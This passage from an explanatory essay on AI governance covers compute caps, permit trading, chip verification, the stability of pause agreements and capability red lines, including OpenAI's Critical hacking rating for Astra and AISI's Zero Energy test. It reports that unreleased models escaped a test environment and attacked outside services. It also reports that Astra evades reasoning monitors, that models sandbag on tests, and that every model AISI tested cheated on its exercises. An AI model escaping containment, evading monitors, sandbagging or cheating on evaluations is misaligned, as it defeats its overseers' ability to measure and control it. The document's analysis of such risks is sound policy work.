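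*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes limiting each run, partly by building FLOP caps into the chips. An expert panel would lower the limit whenever a new model reached a known level of performance with less compute. This is less drastic than banning research, but the panel could act only after somebody had built the more efficient model.

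### Plan A's cap on chips and robots

The best-known proposal for a shared total appears in AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and slow AI development. They pause it in 2035, at about the level of the best human experts, and resume it in 2040.

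The two countries and their partners also agree to let production of robots and computing hardware grow no more than fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, gives the resulting American caps for 2032 as 80 million robots and computing hardware equal to 5 billion H100s. It reports that companies need a permit for each robot, at a price of around $200,000. If all 80 million permits sold at that price, they would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the cap-and-trade proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, since only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37.

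Plan A's cap is a budget in that a permit held by one company isn't available to another. But the total grows so fast that the cap alone would hardly restrain AI. At Grok 4's efficiency, 5 billion H100s could repeat that model's training run in three minutes. The cap is meant to soften the economic shock and to stop either country from outgrowing the other. Plan A limits the danger from AI itself with a separate ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together.

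### Two companies and a hundred permits

Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, comes closer to a carbon budget for training. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs in a given period and auction permits, which companies could trade. Each company's permits would cover more or less compute depending on a *risk multiplier*, set after independent evaluators had examined its safeguards:

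permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

Suppose each permit covers 10^25 FLOP at a multiplier of 1, and the regulator issues 100 for the year. Two companies get 50 each, and both want to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4. Company A has strong safeguards and Company B has weak ones.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Permits needed for the planned run | 40 | 75 |
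| Permits at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Permits after A sells 10 to B | 40 | 60 |
| Largest run it can then do | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |

If permits cost $10 million each, about as much as the compute, A earns $100 million for being careful, while B pays $100 million and still has to shrink its run by a fifth. If B improved its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1, it could do the full run with its original 50 permits. B should therefore be willing to spend at least $100 million on safety, and this incentive is the main attraction of the scheme.

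The same money would put pressure on the evaluators, because a change of 0.5 in the multiplier is worth more than $100 million to the company they are examining. Generous evaluators could also loosen the cap without a vote. If both companies got their multipliers down to 0.5, the 100 permits would cover 2 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^27. That would be fine if their compute really had become half as dangerous, but nobody can yet measure that.

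A shared total also lets one company buy all 100 permits. A could then do a single run of 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, larger than any in the public record, without exceeding the cap. If the danger from AI comes mainly from the largest model, trading could increase that danger, and the regulator would also need to limit the compute used in each run.

Multipliers only compare companies with one another, so the evaluators don't need to know how dangerous a FLOP is in absolute terms. Somebody still has to choose the total, and Christoph gives no figure or method for finding one. He accepts that "compute is not harm" and wants permits to be one layer among several, alongside evaluations and incident reporting. He also expects companies to split large runs to stay below the threshold for high-stakes runs. He replies that banks already hold capital according to the riskiness of their loans, with similar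 problems of measurement and gaming, and that an imperfect price is better than none.

### Allowances for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes limiting inference instead of training, to save electricity and help smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all AI compute would be harsh and bad for research. Inference uses enough compute to matter. They estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer users' questions, roughly as much as a leading training run.

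Each company would receive free "AI Allowances", measured in power, according to this formula:

allowances = FLOP the company uses × benchmark power per FLOP × adjustment factor

A company that needs less power per FLOP than the benchmark has allowances left over, which it can sell to less efficient rivals or save for later years. But a company that doubles its FLOP gets about twice the allowances, so the total number of allowances isn't fixed. Chips that use half the power per FLOP would also let a company run twice as many operations, unless the regulator tightened the benchmark to match.

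Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute under their scheme, but the proof depends on the price of allowances. Without trading, a company in their model uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOP, where a is the cost of each FLOP and k describes how quickly performance improves with compute. With trading, a becomes a + b, where b is the price of an allowance. If k is 1 and allowances double the cost of a FLOP, use falls by 29%. The number of allowances doesn't appear in the result because the model takes the price as given. In a real market, if the regulator issued too many allowances, the price and the reduction in compute would both fall towards zero.

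### Europe's surplus of carbon permits

The EU's carbon market opened in 2005. A power station or factory in the scheme has to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the EU limits the number of allowances. According to the European Commission, governments had no reliable emissions data at first and based the caps on estimates. They issued more allowances than companies needed. Companies couldn't save the spare ones for the scheme's second phase, and the price of an allowance fell to zero in 2007.

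The EU let companies save allowances after that, but the financial crisis cut emissions, and by 2013 companies had about two billion surplus allowances, roughly a year's worth. In 2019 the EU began to take surplus allowances off the market automatically, and it has since made the cap fall faster. Christoph estimates that the emissions the scheme covers have fallen by roughly 47%. The market did recover from a very bad start, though the recession and cheaper wind and solar power account for some of the fall in emissions.

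An AI regulator would probably repeat the early mistake, because companies publish little about their compute use, which changes much faster than emissions do. If the regulator expected demand to grow fivefold a year and it grew only threefold, after two years there would be nearly three times as many permits as companies needed. If the rates were reversed, companies would have only about a third of the permits they wanted and would lobby hard for more.

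Saving training permits would also be riskier than saving carbon permits, because the timing of emissions hardly matters. A company that saved ten years of training permits could use them all on one enormous run. Training permits should therefore expire, even though expiry sent Europe's early carbon price to zero.

### Who would hold the permits

The EU could share out allowances because it had a parliament to pass laws and courts to enforce them. Nobody has managed to divide the global carbon budget among countries. Divided equally, the remaining 130 billion tonnes come to about 16 tonnes per person. An average American emits that much in a little over a year, an average Chinese person in about two years and an average Indian in about seven. If governments instead divided the budget in proportion to current emissions, every country's share would last just over three years, and the biggest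 emitters would get the most.

India and many poorer countries argue that past emissions should count as well. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but has produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels, so on that principle it used up its share long ago. Governments accepted in 1992 that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", but never agreed on a formula. The Paris Agreement instead lets each country choose its own target, which is one reason the targets together are too weak to limit warming to 1.5°C.

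AI permits would start the same argument with the countries in different positions. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the shares of compute that the scenario assumes before the deal and in 2040, which can be set beside shares by population:

| Basis for dividing compute | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute held before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
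| Plan A's division in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Equal share for each person | 4% | 17% | 79% |

*Plan A by AI 2040* calls this the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and says there is no obvious focal point between American and Chinese interests. The United States would object to caps on robots based on how many each country already has, because China makes far more of them. China could make the same objection about chips. A deal covering both chips and robots might be easier to reach than a deal covering only one, since each side would have something to concede.

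Past use is a weaker basis for allocating permits for AI compute than for carbon dioxide emissions. Old training runs add little to today's danger, so the companies that did them don't owe the world much, but they haven't earned a right to do more either. Allocating permits by past use would also reward whoever trained the most just before the rules began. Bornstein and Bedi describe how carbon markets give each company permits for a fixed fraction of its emissions in a base period. If AI companies expected 90 permits for every 100 units of compute they used in 2027, they would have a strong incentive to use as much as possible that year. Choosing a base year that has already passed, as in the 0.2 target, would prevent that.

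An auction seems the best way to allocate permits among companies. It doesn't reward companies for past racing, and the public gets the money. The richest companies would win most of the permits, but they already do most of the large training runs. Among countries, equal shares per person have the strongest moral case, because a catastrophe would threaten everybody, whether or not their country builds AI. Countries without AI companies could sell their permits, and Christoph similarly wants auction revenue to pay for testing and AI infrastructure in poorer countries. But the United States is very unlikely to accept the 4% of permits its population would give it, or to let its companies sell permits to Chinese rivals. The most likely result is that the major powers bargain over a national cap for each and allow trading only within their own borders.

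Countries would still have to bargain after settling their shares. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they reach a compromise. One of the scenario's creators replied that even a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present, and invited better ideas. That may be true, but countries are less likely to sign a treaty if they can't tell how it will settle disputes.

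### Finding the chips

These schemes all depend on knowing who is using how much compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because advanced AI requires it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outlines workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

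*Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, explains how its inspections would work. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the United States and China could station inspectors there and follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Most existing chips are in huge buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country could then send auditors with monitoring equipment to the other's data centres. Alexander says the equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

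The missing 1.5% is about a tenth of OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using only its hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, assuming nobody finds a much more efficient method in the meantime. In a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone who seems to be on the team argues that sudden breakthroughs requiring little compute have been rare.

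Chips could also report where they are, which would reduce the need for visits. But they would prove their identity with a secret key stored on the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make a chip in one country appear to be in another. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, checking only a model's total training FLOP, or how a data centre divides its time between training and inference, would probably not be enough either. Inspectors would have to look more closely at what the chips are doing.

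Closer inspection threatens privacy. The critique of Plan A points out that governments could read almost everything people type to an AI. The scenario protects some conversations, but the best-protected category is limited to hardware equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide, while the unprotected one may have up to 100 billion, a million times as many. The Plan A team replied that the deal would still work with a much larger protected share. Ordinary computers would stay outside the system at first. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips, or redesign them so that they can't train AI, only if production looked likely to reach about twice today's level.

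### How compute growth wears down an agreement

Even a well-monitored agreement may not last. Alexander gives the example of New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that an AI pause has the added weakness that cheating gets easier the longer the pause lasts.

Gan models two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the leader stopped and the follower kept going, the follower would take 12 months to catch up. It gets 81% of its early progress by copying the leader's methods, and as it gets closer there is less left to copy. So if both countries agreed to pause and the follower cheated, the leader would have 12 months to find out and start again.

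In the model, both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to use. If it starts after one year of the pause, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7.

Gan then asks whether each country would keep to the agreement. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, complying is at least as good as cheating when

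2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

which means that p has to be at least 32%. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors need to work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheat, and that costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, this limit is reached when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

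Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. Doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start, since the countries would need nearly 14 months' warning and have only 12. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says that some of the payoffs aren't based on evidence, and the result assumes that overtaking a rival during the pause is decisive. In his main example, the leader would still reach the most advanced level first, after a planned restart at 36 months. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

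The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. In Gan's example, compute has grown about ninefold by month 18.9. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes the scenario's estimate that compute would grow by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. In the middle of that range, ninefold growth would take nearly five years, about as long as Plan A's pause. The mechanism still favours a cap on hardware over a cap on training runs, because the time to catch up wouldn't shrink if compute didn't grow.

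Fairer shares of compute would let a follower catch up sooner. A follower six months behind would take 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Plan A raises China's compute from a tenth of America's to more than half. That may persuade China to sign, but it would also leave the United States less time to respond if China cheated.

### Hardware stored up for a sudden jump

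The same growth in compute would matter even more if an agreement collapsed. Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. The scenario pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets total compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

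Some readers doubt that hardware could speed things up so much. A commenter on Davidson's essay points out that more chips don't shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result. *Plan A by AI 2040* also questions whether speed is what makes an intelligence explosion dangerous. How well people understand AI safety when it starts may matter more, and a long pause would give them time to learn. Davidson accepts that extra compute has safety benefits, because it lets developers use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow.

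Plan A relies mainly on making the deal ruinous to break. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the other. If either country catches the other cheating, it can destroy the other's data centres.

Davidson doubts that either country would actually attack. Detecting a violation might take several days, which could be too slow, and the cheating country could copy its best model elsewhere before the attack. The injured country would expect to lose its own data centres in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Plan A needs each side to be willing to strike first, while nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to.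 The critique of Plan A adds that radar can show that missiles are in the air, while experts might argue for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

Davidson tentatively prefers to stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. A contributor to Plan A favours something similar in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, and thinks that tight limits on the supply of compute could often gain 15 to 30 years on their own. Stopping production would leave no store of hardware for a sudden jump, and would stop Gan's clock. MIRI's draft limits training runs but not the number of chips, so hardware could still accumulate. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have almost a hundred times as much after five years of a ban on large runs.

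The risk in freezing hardware is that better software can still spread. Unlike chips, new methods can leak to hidden projects, and every improvement makes the missing 1.5% more useful. The risk is smaller if the best methods work only at large scale, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. A cap on chips would then slow software progress too, and hidden projects would gain little from the methods they copied. But if the best methods also work at small scale, the cap would fail even if no one broke it.

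## Red lines for AI capabilities

A cap on chips can fail if someone finds a way to build a dangerous model with fewer of them. A limit on what a model can do would still apply, however little compute the model took to train. It would also allow large but harmless models, such as one trained to forecast the weather.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank three ways of estimating capability by accuracy and cost. Training compute is the cheapest and least accurate, and its relationship to capability changes as methods improve. General benchmarks are more accurate, though a model may have seen the questions during training. Dangerous-capability tests, in which experts check whether a model can help with something like a biological weapon or a cyberattack, are the most accurate and the most expensive. Toh and Jain would put a model under stricter control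 because of a high compute figure, but wouldn't exempt it because of a low one.

Nobody can test a model before it exists, a drawback of capability red lines that Heim and Koessler also noted. A red line therefore needs a rule for what to do with a model that has already crossed it.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Red lines can apply to uses, behaviours or capabilities. A red line on uses restricts what people do with AI, for instance by making it a crime to attack a hospital's computers with it. A red line on behaviours covers what an AI system does, whether or not anybody asked for it, so a company might have to shut down any model that breaks into a computer without permission. A red line on capabilities covers what a model could do if somebody tried to get it to. For example, a government might forbid companies to build a model that can break into a well-protected network by itself.

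Red lines on capabilities give the earliest warning, since testers can find a skill before anybody misuses it. But banning a capability also gives up the most benefits. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is as useful to defenders as to attackers, and a ban would take the skill from both. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to ban uses instead. Since February 2025, for example, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats some of them unfairly as a result.

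An incident in July 2026 showed that AI models can cross a behavioural red line without reaching a capability red line. Several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to a 2026 report by IFP, a think tank in Washington. One target was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. At the time, OpenAI had not given any model its top rating for hacking, and the first model that later received it played no part in the attack.

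### What scientists, companies and governments have signed

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed five red lines. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Under the proposal, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. No system should greatly help people build weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out very costly cyberattacks on its own, or be able to keep misleading its makers about whether it could cross the other lines.

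The scientists attached no tests or pass marks to these lines. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval. An engineer who starts an AI agent in the morning and lets it adjust a training program all day has approved the task, but perhaps not every change the agent makes.

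Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish thresholds at which the risks from their models would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own models, so one may release a model whose risks another would consider intolerable. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed at the same summit to work on common thresholds for severe risks.

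The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with ways to enforce it, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The organisers offered examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, but left the list to governments. This made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest part, which is deciding what the red lines should be.

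With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reported. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits or deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The agreements between the largest powers concern how AI is used. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

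### How company thresholds work

AI companies have gone further than governments in defining capability levels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework with thresholds at which the company must strengthen its security and its controls on use. Most of these thresholds do not ban a capability.

Anthropic's policy originally grouped its precautions into numbered safety levels. In May 2025 the company first applied the third level, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

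OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. The company may not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because it could do harm from inside the company. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges whether its own precautions are good enough.

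### The "Critical" level for hacking

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the written definition for one capability. Part of it concerns *zero-day* flaws, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help
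- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal

Neither condition includes a number, so OpenAI's staff have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened".

On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out this level in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests used to decide. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws. Because the model might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a private test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that were both well protected, and it found unknown flaws in both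 and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

The safeguards had to guard against both malicious users and the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate detection systems to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. At first, the company gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills, and it planned a programme for defenders later.

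OpenAI uses automated monitors to check the model's reasoning and actions, to guard against it acting on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

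Crossing the line also slowed OpenAI's work. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. OpenAI attributes these delays to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results, and the two-week pause followed the incident, so outsiders can't tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed the company.

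The framework's 2025 version had seemed stricter, calling for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified safeguards adequate for that level. Instead, the company paused the work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the rest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after the company first said it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

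### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since tested how well OpenAI's models can attack a protected network. Its earlier tests were easier. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

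*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. A security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many of the practices experts recommend to real companies. The builders of earlier test networks had planted a weak route for models to find, but this time they planted none.

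| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No person helped in any of the runs. Both Astra models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks.

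AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. Nobody was defending the network during the runs, and a real security team might have noticed an intruder in the 15 hours a typical run took. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

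AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results mainly concern the second condition, a complete attack on a well-protected target. Results from one undefended network would be weak evidence by themselves, but OpenAI's experts had also watched Astra defeat a real browser and a real operating system. The rating seems right, although it doesn't mean that the models can break into any target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that Astra solved none of the challenges in the evaluation's hardest category.

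The Beijing scientists' red line on cyberattacks was stricter than OpenAI's threshold, since they wanted no AI system to be *able* to carry out a very costly attack on its own. GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off has probably crossed that line, but this had no consequences because no government had adopted the line. OpenAI's threshold led to new safeguards and some delay because the company had written down in advance what it would do.

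### Changing the rules at the line

OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. In the two and a half months between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by 61%, but both models have the same rating. When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, it said it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise the framework.

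Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards and could not develop a model further if that risk was still Critical. Under the 2025 version, it rates the model's underlying capability and then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for what counts as minimising them.

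Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticized the company for no longer promising to test every fine-tuned version of its models. The new framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

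Anthropic made a similar retreat in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever other developers did. The revised policy drops that promise and separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued.

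This is a reasonable worry, but every company in a race would raise it. In the Magdeburg game, players kept their pledges when they could see that the group would otherwise lose everything. But a company that expects its rivals to cross the line anyway gains little by stopping, so a voluntary threshold can improve its precautions but is unlikely to stop it.

The precautions can also weaken as models improve. OpenAI's monitors depend on reading a model's reasoning, and the company found that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major model's safety documents, thinks the monitors could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape for now, but sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix the problem. If the trend continues, safeguards that were sufficient for the first model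 to cross the threshold may not be sufficient for its successors.

### Gradual skills and sudden success

A capability line may mark a real change or be a chosen number like 1.5°C, depending partly on how skills develop. Hacking skill has grown fast but fairly steadily. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the length almost triples in a year, and at the second it grows almost sixfold. Two later models beat both trends, though AISI didn't know whether that was the start of a faster trend.

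Irregular's results also show gains at several levels of difficulty. Its FrontierCyber tests ask models to find flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. How difficult a task is for people is evidently a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model, which is a problem for any red line drawn between two of the categories.

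On Zero Energy, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and both Astra models always succeeded. Steady improvement can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps. Suppose a model has to get all 32 steps of an attack right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will finish the attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it will finish about half the time, and at 99.5%, about 85%. Real attackers can retry a step or look for another route, which should make the jump less sharp but not eliminate it.

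The danger from a model can therefore rise steeply even when its skill rises gradually. This makes some capability red lines more plausible as real thresholds than the 1.5°C warming limit. But the skill level at which danger rises steeply differs between targets and changes when a target improves its defences, so no single score separates safe models from dangerous ones.

### What tests miss

A successful test is strong evidence that a model has a capability, since a model that broke into Zero Energy is able to do so. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because it may only have needed the right tool or more time.

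Whether a model crosses a red line can depend on how much computing power it is given. AISI let the strongest models process up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at The Last Ones, and a determined attacker could pay for more. Later tools can also add skills to a finished model. A developer who tests a model once, with the tools available at the time, therefore learns only the minimum it can do.

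Models can also deliberately score below their ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, showed that some models would deliberately get arithmetic wrong after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove their skills. A model has to recognise tests to sandbag only in them, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on one set of biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz notes that this could be sandbagging, but the scores alone can't show whether the model was sandbagging or was slightly worse at biology.

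Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five broke the rules. Examiners who miss a forbidden shortcut will overrate the skill the exercise was meant to measure, but if they catch it and throw out the run, they may underrate how resourceful the model is.

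Good tests also become too easy quickly. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer. The test took five months to build, and models beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI can still compare future models by how quickly and cheaply they get in, but the number of successes can't go any higher.

Even a perfect test covers only the model that the testers had. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's published models for less than $200. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public. Epoch AI estimates that published models trail the best closed ones in hacking by six or seven months, so one could match GPT-6 Astra by about March or April 2027. OpenAI's restrictions on who may use Astra's most dangerous skills would then matter much less. The threshold would have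 given defenders about half a year, which is valuable only if they use it to repair their systems.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that not having observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same reasoning applies to dangerous skills, and supports the standard that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used, which is to take precautions once a company can no longer rule out a skill. Waiting for proof of the skill would mean taking fewer precautions with models that are harder to test.

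### AI that does AI research

Most red lines concern one kind of damage, such as hacking or biological weapons. AI that automates AI research could bring companies closer to all of these lines at once. If it made progress much faster, a company might pass several thresholds in the time it now takes to test for one. Automated AI research is therefore the strongest candidate for a red line that marks a qualitative change.

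Clymer and colleagues drew two such lines after a workshop with 20 experts from universities, companies, campaign groups and governments. AI crosses the first when it automates most of a company's internal research and engineering. By their definition, this has happened when the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

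The definition is vivid but hard to apply, because no company will try both and compare the results. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching other signs, including how much code AI writes, how long a task it can complete and how useful staff find it. These can all rise gradually, so a company's managers would probably agree in hindsight that they had crossed the line in the past year but be unable to say in which month.

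AI crosses the second line when it can improve itself or other systems to a catastrophic level, meaning that they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. It must be able to do this within about a year, with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. The compute limit is generous. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, so the limit is about 10^29, which would take the Colossus 2 data centre nearly four years. Nobody can safely check this line by experiment either, since a successful test would create a system with catastrophic capabilities.

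Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Before AI crosses the first threshold, they want developers to understand how their systems are trained and tested, and to be able to catch AI agents that misuse compute. Before it crosses the second, they want companies to be ready to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks, and to be able to stop anyone, including an AI system, from stealing a model. They estimated in 2025 that most of this would take more than two years to prepare.

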